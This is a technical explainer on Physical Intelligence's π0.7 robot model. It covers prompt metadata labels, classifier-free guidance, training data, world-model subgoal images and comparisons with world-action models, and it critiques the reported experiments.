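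The amount of practice was modest. For espresso, the researchers ran one round of 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. For box building, they ran two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. The number of boxes built per hour fell after the first round and reached about twice the starting level after the second.

Most of these gains came after both practice and additional human guidance. The best evidence that the robot improved through practice alone is the T-shirt and shorts test, which used only the robot's own attempts, 300 in each of two rounds. Successes per hour still rose by 50%.

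Another test required a shirt to end up with its collar facing up, and the final model succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to practice without human corrections, but the appendix lists correction episodes for the same experiment, so the result is weaker evidence for uncorrected practice than it first appears. RECAP also still needed people to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

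### What π0.7 keeps and what it adds

π0.7 uses recordings from these specialists as training data, and its labels have much the same purpose as "Advantage: positive". However, people assign its labels for quality and mistakes, and the speed label comes from the length of the recording, so π0.7 needs no value function. The labels also let one model learn from good and bad attempts at many tasks, whereas π\*0.6 required a separate round of practice and fine-tuning for each specialist.

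Most of π0.7's network comes from earlier models. Flow matching and the separate expert weights date from π0, and adaptive RMSNorm and the written subtasks date from π0.5. The Gemma 3 pairing, the 448-pixel images and the built-in gradient stop were already in π0.6. π0.5 and π0.6 generated their own subtasks, but in π0.7 the separate high-level policy generates them.

π0.7 adds the history encoder, subgoal images and more detailed prompts. The history encoder had already been tried on π0.6 in the MEM study, and Ai and colleagues name subgoal images as the core architectural addition to that version. None of these additions requires a large new component inside π0.7. Apart from the small matrix for joint positions, π0.7 appears to be almost the same network as π0.6. If so, its improvements over π0.6 must come from its inputs, data and training, and from the two outside models.

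## Prompts that say how to act as well as what to do

The text of a π0.7 prompt can have six fields. In Ai and colleagues' sample prompt, the text comes between the images and the joint positions. Two fields give the robot's task, which is to peel vegetables, and its next step, which is to pick up the peeler. The other four give a speed, a quality score, whether the robot makes a mistake, and the type of command the model should output. The table below changes one field of this prompt at a time.

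| Field | Sample value | New value | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | tidy the counter | The arm still picks up the peeler, but may grip it for putting away instead of for peeling |
| Subtask | pick up the peeler | pick up the cucumber | The arm reaches for the cucumber |
| Speed | 8000 | 5000 | The robot moves faster and pauses less |
| Quality | 5 | 2 | The robot works less carefully and may leave strips of peel |
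| Mistake | false | true | The robot is more likely to fumble this step, for example by missing the peeler |
| Control mode | joint | ee | The arm moves in much the same way, but the model outputs gripper poses instead of joint angles |

These are the intended effects, but Ai and colleagues do not report changing one field and measuring the result, so it is unclear how closely the robot's pace follows the number in the speed field. Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on their own policies in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*. The robot's behavior shifted reliably towards the requested level, and its measured score fell within the matching range.

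The speed field contains the length of the whole episode in time steps, so a higher number means a slower robot. At 50 steps per second, 8,000 steps take 160 seconds and 5,000 take 100. The length comes from the recording and is rounded to the nearest 500, so a length between 1,750 and 2,250 steps becomes 2,000.

People assign the other two labels. The quality score rates the whole episode from 1 to 5. The mistake label applies only to one segment and marks errors such as failing to grasp an object or carrying out the wrong subtask. Speed, quality and mistakes make up the episode metadata.

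### Joint angles or gripper poses

The control mode determines what the model's output numbers mean. For an arm with six joints, six numbers could be the joint angles or the position and orientation of the gripper. "Ee" stands for end effector, the tool at the end of the arm.

Ai and colleagues used their earlier models to compare joint control with gripper-pose control on tasks where the test robot differed from the robot in the recordings. They found no substantial difference, although poses might be expected to transfer better because a given pose, unlike a given set of joint angles, puts the gripper in the same place whether the arm is long or short. They therefore used joint control for π0.7's own transfer tests and did not repeat the comparison with that model.

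### Why poor recordings need labels

Without labels, a model reproduces the poor recordings along with the good ones, and the problem grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the operators did each step cleanly in 90% of the recordings. A model that matches this rate independently at each step completes all ten cleanly in $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of its runs. In practice the steps are not independent, because the model's input includes past frames that show how the run has gone so far, but even a modest share of poor recordings can lead to mistakes in many long runs.

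Labels let the model learn from a fumbled pickup without treating it as the normal way to pick something up. The recording still shows what a peeler looks like from the wrist camera, how it slides when the gripper pushes it, and perhaps how the operator recovered.

A label can teach this distinction only if its value varies in the training data. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) describes a robot model whose prompts also contain an episode length, a smoothness score and a success field. The recordings used for this all show successful attempts, so the success field is always true and the model never learns what "false" means. In π0.7, "Mistake: false" can be useful because the training data also contains many examples with "Mistake: true".

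### Where the recordings come from

Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on these kinds of data:

- demonstrations by human operators on many types of robots, in laboratories, mock homes and real homes, including failed and clumsy attempts
- runs by the company's earlier models, most of them from evaluations
- human corrections during such runs
- public robot datasets
- videos of people doing tasks, filmed from their own point of view
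- web data, such as questions about images, object locations, video captions and plain text

Physical Intelligence does not publish the size of the dataset or the share of each source. It excluded earlier models' runs on any test of generalization from the data, so that π0.7 could not learn from those attempts.

The runs by earlier models include those that the π\*0.6 specialists produced during reinforcement learning. Training on these runs is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's behavior. This puts several specialists' skills into one model, but someone still has to train the specialists first, which takes practice runs and human corrections.

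### Training with gaps, running with fixed values

Training removes all three metadata labels from 15% of the examples. In the rest, it removes each label independently with a probability of 5%. All three therefore remain in $0.85\times0.95^3$, or about 73%, of the examples. This teaches the model to work with any combination of labels, including none.

The control mode always stays in the prompt. Ai and colleagues do not explain this exception, but it is probably there because a model that does not know whether to produce joint angles or gripper poses could output numbers that make sense as neither.

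When the robot runs, the metadata stays the same throughout the task. Quality is always 5, and the mistake label is always false. Speed is set to the 15th percentile of the episode lengths for that task. Out of 100 recordings, this would be roughly the length of the fifteenth shortest. The researchers do not say why they don't use the length of the fastest recording. One plausible reason is that the model has few examples that fast to learn from.

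### Strengthening the labels with guidance

Ai and colleagues can make the metadata count for more through classifier-free guidance (CFG), a technique from image generation. At each of the five denoising steps, the action expert calculates one velocity with the metadata in the prompt and another without it. The program then moves further in the direction of the difference:

$$v=v_{\text{with}}+\beta\,(v_{\text{with}}-v_{\text{without}})$$

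The π0.7 paper states the rule for gradients of the log-probability, but the same weights apply to the velocities. $\beta$ sets the strength, and Physical Intelligence uses values of 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2.

Suppose that for one joint the velocity is 0.4 without the metadata and 0.6 with it. With $\beta=1.3$, the guided velocity is $0.6+1.3\times0.2=0.86$. Amin and colleagues used guidance for π\*0.6 as well, but their formula starts from the velocity without the label, so the same $\beta$ has a weaker effect:

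| β | π0.7's formula | π\*0.6's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1.3 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 1.7 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 2.2 | 1.04 | 0.84 |

A $\beta$ of 1.3 for π0.7 is equivalent to 2.3 for π\*0.6, and 2.2 to 3.2. Amin and colleagues found that high values push actions towards the limits of what the model has learned and can make the robot overly aggressive, so they suggest moderate values, such as 1.5 to 2.5. Two of π0.7's three settings are above that range after conversion. Either π0.7 works with stronger guidance, or one of the printed formulas differs from the code.

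Guidance requires the model to predict reliably without the metadata, which it can do only because the metadata is sometimes removed during training.

### Labels compared with rewards, advantages and filters

π0.7 is trained to match each recorded episode given that episode's labels, including its quality score. Accurately copying a quality-1 episode lowers the loss as much as accurately copying a quality-5 episode, so training does not push the model toward higher scores, as it would if the score were a reward. Operators ask for good work after training, by putting a quality score of 5 in the prompt.

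RECAP's advantage label, unlike π0.7's speed label, accounts for how difficult the situation is. Suppose one shirt lands flat on the table and takes 40 seconds to fold, while another lands in a tangle and takes 70. The second operator may have worked better, but the first recording gets the faster speed label. RECAP would compare each recording with the time its value function predicted for that shirt.

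π0.7 can see which shirt it has in front of it, so it can learn that short episodes go with flat shirts. But if the operators then request a short episode for a tangled shirt, the model may have few recordings that match. The mistake label helps with a related problem, because it can mark one bad segment in an otherwise good episode. There is no matching label for an excellent segment in a poor one.

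Filtering out the bad recordings is simpler, but it discards whatever the model could learn from them. In simulation, Kang and colleagues compared training with quality labels to training on only the best 10% of successful runs. Losing data hurt the filtered model's success rate, while the labeled model improved in both quality and success over repeated rounds of practice.

When Kang and colleagues added failed runs as further low-quality examples, performance got worse. π0.7 also trains on failed runs, but it has a separate mistake label and far more varied data, which may be why the failures do less harm.

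### One model against the specialists

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with the π\*0.6 specialists on folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and building boxes. Without fine-tuning, π0.7 was competitive with the specialist on every task. On the button-up shirt and the boxes, it also completed more successful runs per hour than the specialist. The bar charts have no printed values, so exact differences are not available.

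Physical Intelligence also tested π0.7 on six other tasks: making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt the right way out, driving through a self-closing door, slicing a zucchini, peeling vegetables and replacing a trash bag. π0.7 performed nearly as well as all the specialist models, which for these tasks were versions of π0.6 fine-tuned on demonstrations.

The box comparison may favor π0.7. In the π\*0.6 study, Amin and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the robot built the box and stacked it within 600 seconds, and the full task included attaching a label. Stacking was a particular source of failures. The π0.7 scoring rules require only that the robot fold the box correctly without major damage. The comparison is fair if the researchers reran the specialist under the new rules, but if they reused the old results, π0.7 had an easier task, which could explain some of its higher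 speed.

Guidance could also explain part of the difference. Amin and colleagues tested their specialists without extra guidance by default. Ai and colleagues report using it to get strong performance from π0.7 on dexterous tasks, but they do not say whether the specialists also used it in this comparison.

### Removing the metadata or the robots' own runs

Ai and colleagues trained two reduced versions of π0.7, one without metadata in its prompts and one with metadata but without runs by earlier models in its training data. They tested both on the four π\*0.6 tasks. The full model did better than both on all four, most clearly in successful runs per hour.

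The second version's result is good evidence that π0.7 gained from the specialists' recordings. The first version's result is harder to interpret, because a model trained without metadata also cannot use guidance on it. The difference between that version and the full model therefore combines the benefit of labels in training with the benefit of amplifying them when the robot runs. Testing the full model with guidance switched off would separate the two, but the paper does not include such a test.

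The speed setting may complicate the second comparison. The specialists were fast, so their runs probably lower the 15th percentile of episode lengths. If the researchers recalculated the percentile without those runs, they would have prompted the reduced model to run at a slower pace.

The paper also does not report a version that leaves out both the metadata and the earlier models' runs. That comparison would show whether the labels mainly make those runs safe to use or help just as much with human demonstrations.

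### The eight laundry models

In another experiment, Ai and colleagues ranked human operators' recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and fold quality. They made four training sets from the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and all of the recordings. For each set, they trained one model with metadata and one without.

The models with metadata kept improving as the sets grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without metadata, adding the poorer recordings could make the model worse. This comparison is the most direct evidence for the method, because the two models in each pair learned from the same recordings. It also suggests that metadata helps with human demonstrations as well as robots' own runs.

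The important comparison between labels and filtering is the labeled model trained on all the data against the best unlabeled model trained on a filtered set. The researchers describe the two trends but do not state the difference in performance between these two models. If it is small, filtering might be good enough for a company that cares about only one task. For a general model, labels also remove the need to find the best cutoff for each task.

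The experiment covers one task, with one trained model per condition. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its success rate noticeably, so a steady rise across four models may be partly due to chance.

### Quality labels outside the company

Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) independently tested quality labels like π0.7's in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, repeating the training with different seeds. They trained π0.5 and two other VLAs, SmolVLA and X-VLA, on 5,000 demonstrations that people gave in simulation, many with hesitations or detours. A program scored each demonstration by how steadily it progressed and added a quality tag from 1 to 5 to the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24 new tasks, with tag 5 on every demonstration, and included tag 5 in the test prompts.

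The first two columns of numbers give success rates from the initial training run. The last column gives the average relative change over three runs, with its standard deviation.

| Model | Without tags | With tags | Average change over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | +3.9% ± 5.8 |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | +23.4% ± 45.4 |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | +5.6% ± 5.4 |

Tags helped on average for every model, but the variation between runs was about as large as the gain or larger. Across the nine pairs of runs, the tagged model did better in six, worse in two and the same in one. On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 78 of 240 trials with tags and 76 of 240 without.

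Whether tags worked better than filtering depended on the model. In the initial runs, filtering, which kept only the better half of the data, worked better for X-VLA in all four settings compared. For SmolVLA and π0.5, tags generally did better than filtering. For π0.5, giving the better examples more weight in training worked about as well as tags.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether requesting quality 5 matters when the robot runs. X-VLA did better without the tag in all three of its runs. Adding the tag helped SmolVLA in one run and hurt it in two. Quality tags in the training data can therefore be useful even when requesting the top score has no effect or hurts performance.

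These results don't contradict those for π0.7. The study's dataset had only about 35 hours of demonstrations, none of them by earlier robot models. Fine-tuning every model with tag 5 alone may also have weakened the distinction between the tags. π0.7's tests involved no fine-tuning, and its data varies far more in quality, so its labels mark larger differences. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that a quality score in the prompt reliably produces a large improvement.

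### Can a request for quality 5 beat the data?

The labels mostly select which recordings the model imitates. A request for quality 5 makes it imitate the recordings that people scored 5, and the training objective does not define a score of 6.

Selecting for fast runs could by itself explain how π0.7 outperformed some of the specialists it learned from. If a specialist's successful runs were spread evenly between 100 and 200 seconds, they would average 150 seconds, or 24 runs per hour. A model that always worked at the 15th percentile, 115 seconds, would complete 31 runs per hour. That is 30% more than the specialist's average, even though the model would never be faster than the specialist's best runs. To show that π0.7 goes beyond its data, Ai and colleagues would have to compare its runs with the best recordings of the same task.

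Kang and colleagues report that runs with the top label can be better than the best demonstration. They offer two explanations: the model can combine good segments from different recordings, and random variation sometimes produces an unusually good run.

However, combining segments does not by itself improve the average. For example, two 100-second recordings have the same speed label even if one covers the first half of the task in 40 seconds and the second half in 60, and the other does the reverse. A model that picks each half at random from these recordings finishes in 80 seconds a quarter of the time, but it takes 120 seconds just as often, so its average is still 100.

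Kang and colleagues solve this by repeating the process. They collect the successful runs, label each by the quality it achieved, recalculate the boundaries between the labels and train again. The 80-second runs then get a better label than the rest, so the next model can be prompted to produce runs like them. After several rounds, the policies' successful runs were well beyond the range of the original demonstrations.

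π0.7's training resembles one round of this process, because it includes labeled runs by earlier models. Its speed setting can improve from one generation to the next, since each batch of faster runs lowers the 15th percentile. Its quality setting has a fixed ceiling of 5, unless the people who assign the scores become stricter.

Guidance is another way to go beyond the recordings. Suppose the gripper averages 10 centimeters per second across all recordings and 12 in those with the requested labels, with the same bell-shaped spread in both. With $\beta=1.3$, the formula shifts the average to $12+1.3\times2=14.6$ centimeters per second. If the spread is narrow, this is faster than in any recording. The program has no information about whether the robot can still hold the peeler at that speed, which may be why Amin and colleagues warn against high values of $\beta$.

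### What the labels leave uncertain

Ai and colleagues describe the human labels as coarse. They do not publish the scoring instructions or measure how often two people give the same episode the same score. It is also unclear how scorers should weigh a neat result against awkward execution, or whether a 5 for folding is comparable to a 5 for espresso.

Computed scores still need to be used with judgment. Yan and colleagues had three people mark the unproductive parts of 50 demonstrations and compared the results with their two automatic measures. The rank correlations were 0.61 and 0.53, where 1 means an identical order. They acknowledge that measures of progress can undervalue necessary preparation and recovery from mistakes.

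Labels can also come from a learned critic. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains one using only the outcomes of runs, then uses its estimates to label individual action chunks. It also has a label for uncertain cases, whereas π0.7's annotators apparently have to choose a score.

The speed labels are objective, but they are less useful for short tasks because they are rounded to the nearest 500 steps. At 50 steps per second, episodes of 6 and 14 seconds both get the label 500, even though the second takes more than twice as long. The rounding makes little difference to a three-minute task.

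The same speed value can also mean different things on different robots. In one example, the UR5e pair folds a shirt with a speed value of 2,000. If this counts the robot's control steps, it means 100 seconds at 20 steps per second but only 40 seconds at 50. π0.7 had no recordings of the UR5e pair folding laundry, so the number must come from other robots or from the researchers' judgment. A new task such as loading an air fryer has the same problem, because there is no 15th percentile without recordings of the task.

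## Subgoal images and the world model that draws them

The text in a π0.7 prompt can specify the next step and the manner of working, but it leaves out most of the geometry. For example, "open the fridge door" does not specify whether the gripper should grasp the handle from the side or hook it from above. A subgoal image can supply such details by showing how the scene should look a few seconds later or at the end of the current subtask.

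The front camera's subgoal image is usually the best of the three for showing what should happen to the objects, such as how far the door should swing. The wrist images show up close how the gripper should hold the handle.

### Finding the motion between two pictures

Subgoal images give the model a view of the near future alongside the present, and it has to find the motion that links them. Roboticists call this an inverse dynamics problem. Suppose the wrist camera shows a handle 10 centimeters in front of the open gripper, and the subgoal image shows the fingers closed around it one second later. The commands for that second must move the gripper forward 10 centimeters and close it. Without the subgoal image, the instruction would allow other grips, speeds and pauses.

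Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 trains significantly faster with subgoal images, so they include them in only 25% of the examples in each batch. They don't explain the choice further. One likely concern is that a model that almost always had a picture of the result would learn too little about choosing a motion from words and camera images, and would then do poorly when run without subgoal images.

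A quarter of training examples include subgoal images, and training removes the subtask instruction from 30% of those. Out of 1,000 examples, 175 therefore have both the images and the instruction, and 75 have the images without the instruction. In those 75, the model has to work out the next step from the images and the overall task.

### From SuSIE to BAGEL

During training, the subgoal can be a later frame of the same recording. When the robot is operating, that frame does not exist yet, so the world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, has to generate it.

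Researchers have used generated pictures as goals for robots since at least 2018. π0.7's direct predecessor in this is SuSIE, a 2023 system by Kevin Black and several colleagues; Black later worked on π0 and π0.7. The SuSIE team started from an existing image-editing model, which had already learned from web pictures what an instruction should change in a scene. π0.7 follows the same approach and keeps SuSIE's interval of four seconds between new pictures.

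Their starting point is BAGEL, a model from 2025 that can interpret, edit and generate images. Its 14 billion parameters are split evenly between a part for understanding and a part for generation. The two parts share attention, much as π0.7's backbone and action expert do. The world model generates a set of subgoal images as follows:

1. A vision transformer converts the three current camera images into tokens that capture what is in the scene. The 7-billion-parameter understanding part processes them.
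2. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images so that it can rebuild them later, converts the same three images into tokens that preserve fine visual detail. The 7-billion-parameter generation part processes these.
3. A third set of tokens starts as random noise. Over 25 steps, the generation part turns it into compressed versions of the three subgoal images.
4. The VAE converts the result back into ordinary pictures.

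The vision transformer splits images of 448 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, and the VAE splits images of 512 by 384 pixels into patches of 16 by 16. Both produce a 32 by 24 grid, or 768 tokens per image. With three sets of tokens for each of three cameras, there are 6,912 image tokens in total. The tokens of the three generated images can attend to each other in both directions, which helps prevent inconsistencies such as a fridge door that is open in one view and closed in another.

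The third step uses flow matching, so the world model can settle on one grip where an average of several would be a blur.

### What the world model learns from

The training objective for the world model is

$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFM}}\big(g_t^{\star},\, g_{\psi}(o_t, \hat{\ell}_t, m)\big)\big]$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $\hat{\ell}_t$ the subtask instruction and $m$ the metadata. The world model is $g_\psi$, with parameters $\psi$, $\mathcal{D}_g$ is its dataset, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFM}}$ is the flow-matching loss. The paper prints "max" instead of "min", which must be a slip, since training has to lower the loss. The paper is also unclear about whether the world model receives the metadata. The formula includes it, but the appendix lists only the instruction and the camera images as inputs.

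The correct answer, $g_t^{\star}$, is the last frame of the current segment, the stretch of a recording that belongs to one subtask. If an operator takes six seconds to open the fridge, the answer is the frame at the end of those six seconds, whether the example starts in the first second or the fifth. If an annotator marks the end a second too late, the answer for "open the fridge door" may show the arm already reaching for the milk. Ai and colleagues report that label quality, above all accurate timing, greatly affected the pictures, so they used only recordings with especially good labels.

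These recordings come from robots and people filming their own hands. The researchers added public image-editing and video datasets so that the world model would keep more of BAGEL's general knowledge, and they hope to pass some of it on to π0.7. For example, the world model might learn from a video of a person what an air fryer looks like when open, then draw an open one in front of the robot. π0.7 would then generate the motion to match.

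### Preparing the policy for generated pictures

Ai and colleagues choose the real subgoal frames for training π0.7 in two ways. With 25% probability, they use the last frame of the segment, as in the world model's training. Otherwise, they pick a random frame from the next four seconds.

The mixture covers the distances that occur when the robot runs. At the start of an eight-second subtask, the generated image shows a moment eight seconds away, and only the end-of-segment frames prepare the model for a goal that distant. During the last four seconds, the goal is within the range of the randomly chosen frames. A quarter of those frames are less than one second ahead. On most of the robots, that is within the action chunk the model is predicting, so the chunk itself has to produce the result shown in the image.

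Real frames are always sharp and consistent with the recorded motion, but generated ones may not be. Ai and colleagues therefore also ran the world model on training recordings and made additional training examples with the generated images in place of the real frames. They report generating a large number of these images but do not give their share of the training data.

When the robot runs, the world model draws new subgoal images whenever the subtask instruction changes or four seconds have passed since the last set. This takes more than a second, during which the robot keeps working towards the old images.

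### Pictures against words alone

To test how much subgoal images help with unusual instructions, Ai and colleagues had robots rearrange objects on a table. The standard instructions resembled those in the training data, such as "pick up the spoon". The complex ones referred to objects indirectly, as in "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" or a request for the object one would use to eat soup. π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all succeeded on the standard instructions. On the complex ones, π0.7 did significantly better than the older models, and generated subgoal images improved its performance further.

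This gain may have little to do with showing π0.7 an image. The world model is much larger than π0.7 and has learned from far more images, so it may be better at inferring that the soup request means the spoon. An image of a gripper holding a spoon could convey this, but a good language model could also rewrite the request as "pick up the spoon", which π0.7 already handles. The researchers did not test this alternative, which would take less compute. Some of the difference could also come from classifier-free guidance, which the world model uses to follow its instruction more closely and π0.7 uses only for the metadata.

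Two other tests reversed a pattern in the training data. In the company's recordings of table bussing, trash goes into the trash bin and dishes go into a bussing bin. In "Reverse Bussing", the robot had to put seven dishes and utensils into the trash and five pieces of trash into the bussing bin, for one point each. A robot that sorted everything as in the recordings would score 0 out of 12, and one that sorted at random would average 6. π0.5 and π0.6 did poorly, and π0.7 did much better.

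In "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", the robot had to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. The generated images were critical for success. Ai and colleagues credit the world model's training on web images, which lets it turn the instruction into a suitable picture. This is plausible, because a large set of image edits has no bias towards putting food in microwaves. The picture may also be a stronger cue than the words, since an image of the plate on a fridge shelf conflicts with π0.7's habit of heading for the microwave.

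A staged photograph could help distinguish between these explanations. An operator would put the plate in the fridge, take a picture with the robot's cameras, and use it as the subgoal. If π0.7 succeeded with the photograph, a picture would be enough to overcome the habit, whichever model had drawn it. It would also help to report the points for moving the plate separately from those for the doors. Four of the six points in this test are for opening and closing the two doors, so a robot that never touched the plate could score 67%.

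π0.7 did about equally well with and without subgoal images on a set of short tasks for which the company had collected no data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice, wiping headphones and spinning a desk fan. The instructions were simple, so images could do little to clarify them. Some of these goals are also hard to show in a still picture, since a fan or a pair of headphones looks much the same before and after the task.

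The subgoal images helped on longer unfamiliar tasks, such as loading an air fryer under a person's step-by-step instructions. They also helped a robot fold shirts, though no laundry recordings had been made on that robot.

### How world-action models differ

In a world-action model, one network predicts both future images and the robot's actions. It usually starts from a video generator, whereas a VLA starts from a VLM. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes this as still a small subfield in October 2025, with new papers now appearing almost daily. Companies known for image and video generators have also built world-action models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) has 7 billion parameters and public weights. Runway's *Praxis-1* also has public weights, but its description does not give a size.

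Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, describe most such models with the formula

$$p(a \mid o, \ell) = \int p(v \mid o, \ell)\; p(a \mid o, \ell, v)\, dv$$

For an observation $o$ and an instruction $\ell$, the first factor predicts the future images $v$, and the second predicts the actions $a$ that lead to them. The integral covers all possible futures, but in practice a model generates one. Some models generate the video before the actions, while others generate both together.

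π0.7 with subgoal images fits the same formula, but two separately trained networks supply the two factors. The world model produces three still pictures in place of a video, and it does so once every few seconds, not for every action chunk. Because it passes on ordinary pictures, Physical Intelligence can replace it without changing π0.7's architecture, or leave it out. The drawback is that π0.7 has to interpret those pictures from scratch, whereas the action part of a world-action model can use the video part's internal activations directly.

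### Does generating the future help?

Yuan and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the robotics company Galaxea, suspected that world-action models benefit mostly from learning to predict video during training, and much less from predicting it while the robot runs. To test this, they built several versions from the same 5-billion-parameter video generator, each with a 1-billion-parameter action expert. One version, Fast-WAM, learns to predict video during training but doesn't predict it when controlling a robot. Another first generates the video and then derives the actions from it.

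Two newer models allow the same comparison within a single set of weights. *Flex-π* (2026) describes a 6-billion-parameter model that predicts color images, 3D geometry and the kinds of objects in a scene. Its model card, *Flex-π · LIBERO*, gives results with and without these predictions. 杨 (2026) reports in *星海图新一代具身基础模型G0.7* that Galaxea's G0.7, released on 24 November 2026, builds on Fast-WAM and can also run either way.

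Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence on the other side in *iWAM*. Using the DROID recordings, they trained Fast-WAM and a model that first generates the future, then tested both in places that were not in the data. The table shows success rates, except where marked as progress.

| Test | Without a generated future | With a generated future |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, RoboTwin (simulated two-armed tasks) | 91.8% | 91.3% |
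| Yuan and colleagues, LIBERO | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Flex-π, LIBERO | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| G0.7, real tasks after further training (progress) | 87.3% | 87.8% |
| G0.7, real robots without further training | 39 of 75 | 39 of 75 |
| Kapoor and colleagues, unfamiliar simulated scenes | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, unfamiliar real scenes | 13.3% | 80.0% |

Learning to predict video helps. When Yuan and colleagues removed video prediction from Fast-WAM's training, success fell to 83.8% on RoboTwin, 93.5% on LIBERO and 10% on towel folding with a real robot. In *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept video prediction but removed the video generator's earlier training on general video, and Fast-WAM's success on RoboTwin fell by 22 to 24 points.

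The disagreement is about whether the robot should also generate the future while it works. The first three rows of the table come from benchmarks whose tasks the models had trained on. Kapoor and colleagues also found almost no difference on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, and consider that benchmark too easy to distinguish the methods. With changed objects, positions and instructions, the model that generated the future scored 51.6% against 44.5%, or 54.4% against 51.3% with a different training procedure. Both gaps are far smaller than the one in the DROID tests.

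In the DROID tests, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials. It often handled the wrong object or abandoned the right one after a missed grasp. The lack of a generated future image cannot fully explain this result, because π0.5 also generates no future images and succeeded in 65.0% of trials in the same simulated scenes. Fast-WAM's action expert seems to have made poor use of what the video network had learned, which better training might fix.

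Kapoor and colleagues' own solution, iWAM, runs the video network once and passes its internal activations to the action expert without finishing a picture. They trained the video network so that this single run contains information about one specific future. iWAM reached 93.3% in simulation, and a variant reached 85.0% on the real robot. These results suggest that the action expert needs information about which of several possible futures to aim for, and that a finished picture is only one way to supply it.

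G0.7's equal scores are the best counterexample, because 75 of the trials involved no training for the specific task. Galaxea trained the model on many robot recordings and first-person human videos, which may have taught it enough to do without a picture. But these were pick-and-place trials, and with 75 in each mode, a true difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed. Galaxea also helped develop Fast-WAM, so its result is not independent confirmation.

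π0.7's own results fit a middle position. Pictures add little when the model can already carry out the instruction, and more when the wording, the task or the robot is unfamiliar. An open question is whether subgoal images also improve π0.7 when it runs without them, in the way that video prediction improves Fast-WAM. Ai and colleagues could find out by training a version that never receives subgoal images, but they do not report one.

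### When the picture is wrong

Ai and colleagues did not test π0.7 with deliberately wrong pictures. The effect probably depends on the kind of error.

Rough images seem to do little harm. Kapoor and colleagues also tried a version that generated its future images in one step instead of the standard eight. It succeeded 92.5% of the time in the simulated scenes, compared with 96.7% for the standard version.

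A generated picture can also be plausible but differ from what the operator did. In one example from Kapoor and colleagues, a robot has to pick up a pair of tongs. In the recording, the gripper closes at the hinge and leaves the tongs slightly open, while in a generated future it closes early around the arms and squeezes them shut. Both might be acceptable, but they require different motions. When the researchers trained an action expert on recorded motions paired with generated futures, its training error stayed well above that of an expert trained with the real futures.

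π0.7's additional training examples have the same problem, and they teach the model to discount the pictures somewhat. Suppose operators grip a fridge handle at heights that vary around the average with a standard deviation of 4 centimeters. Generated pictures miss the height in the recording by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 centimeters. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate gives the picture a weight of

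$$\frac{4^2}{4^2+3^2}=0.64$$

If the picture shows a grip 10 centimeters above the average, the model should aim 6.4 centimeters above the average, which gives the picture a weight of 0.64. This protects the robot against bad pictures but also makes good ones less effective. A model trained only on real frames would give the picture a weight of 1 and copy every error in full.

The discount is right only if the errors in the pictures are as large in training as in use. The world model may have trained on some of the same recordings for which it later drew the additional pictures, and those pictures would probably be better than the ones it draws for a new kitchen. π0.7 would then rely too much on the pictures in the places where they are least accurate. Ai and colleagues do not say whether they kept the two sets of recordings apart.

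Replacing the pictures every four seconds limits the damage from a random error. It doesn't help if the world model draws the wrong goal for an instruction, because the next picture will probably contain the same mistake. It also doesn't help if the high-level policy has chosen the wrong subtask, because the text and the picture will then both describe that subtask.

The world model also works only from the current camera images, so when it draws an open fridge, it has to invent the contents. If someone hides a sponge in one of four drawers, π0.7's image history may show which one, but the world model doesn't have that history. Given only "open the drawer with the sponge", it has to guess, and its picture may contradict π0.7's image history.

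A simple experiment could show how π0.7 resolves such conflicts. Researchers would give the robot the instruction "pick up the spoon" with a subgoal image of the gripper holding a fork, and count how often it picks up each. If it usually picked up the fork, a system that relies on subgoal images would need to check them before the robot acts, and Ai and colleagues describe no such check.

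## Running the model in real time

When π0.7 runs with all its optional parts, three networks work at different speeds in separate threads, so none has to wait for another. π0.7 uses the latest instruction and pictures available each time it starts an action chunk. On most of the robots, this happens every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

### Opening a fridge, second by second

Suppose a robot receives 50 commands per second and carries out 25 from each chunk. π0.7 takes 127 milliseconds to produce a chunk, its slowest published time, and the world model takes 1.25 seconds to produce a set of pictures. The robot has just put down a sponge when the instruction changes to "open the fridge door".

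| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The world model starts drawing an open fridge from the current camera images. π0.7 starts a chunk with the new instruction and the old pictures. |
| 0.14 s | The robot switches to that chunk. |
| 0.5 s and 1 s | π0.7 starts two more chunks, still with the old pictures. |
| 1.25 s | The world model finishes the new pictures. |
| 1.5 s | π0.7 starts the first chunk that uses them. |
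| 1.64 s | The robot switches to this chunk. |
| 5.25 s | Four seconds have passed since the last set, so the world model starts another from the current camera images. |
| 6.5 s | The world model finishes the next set. |

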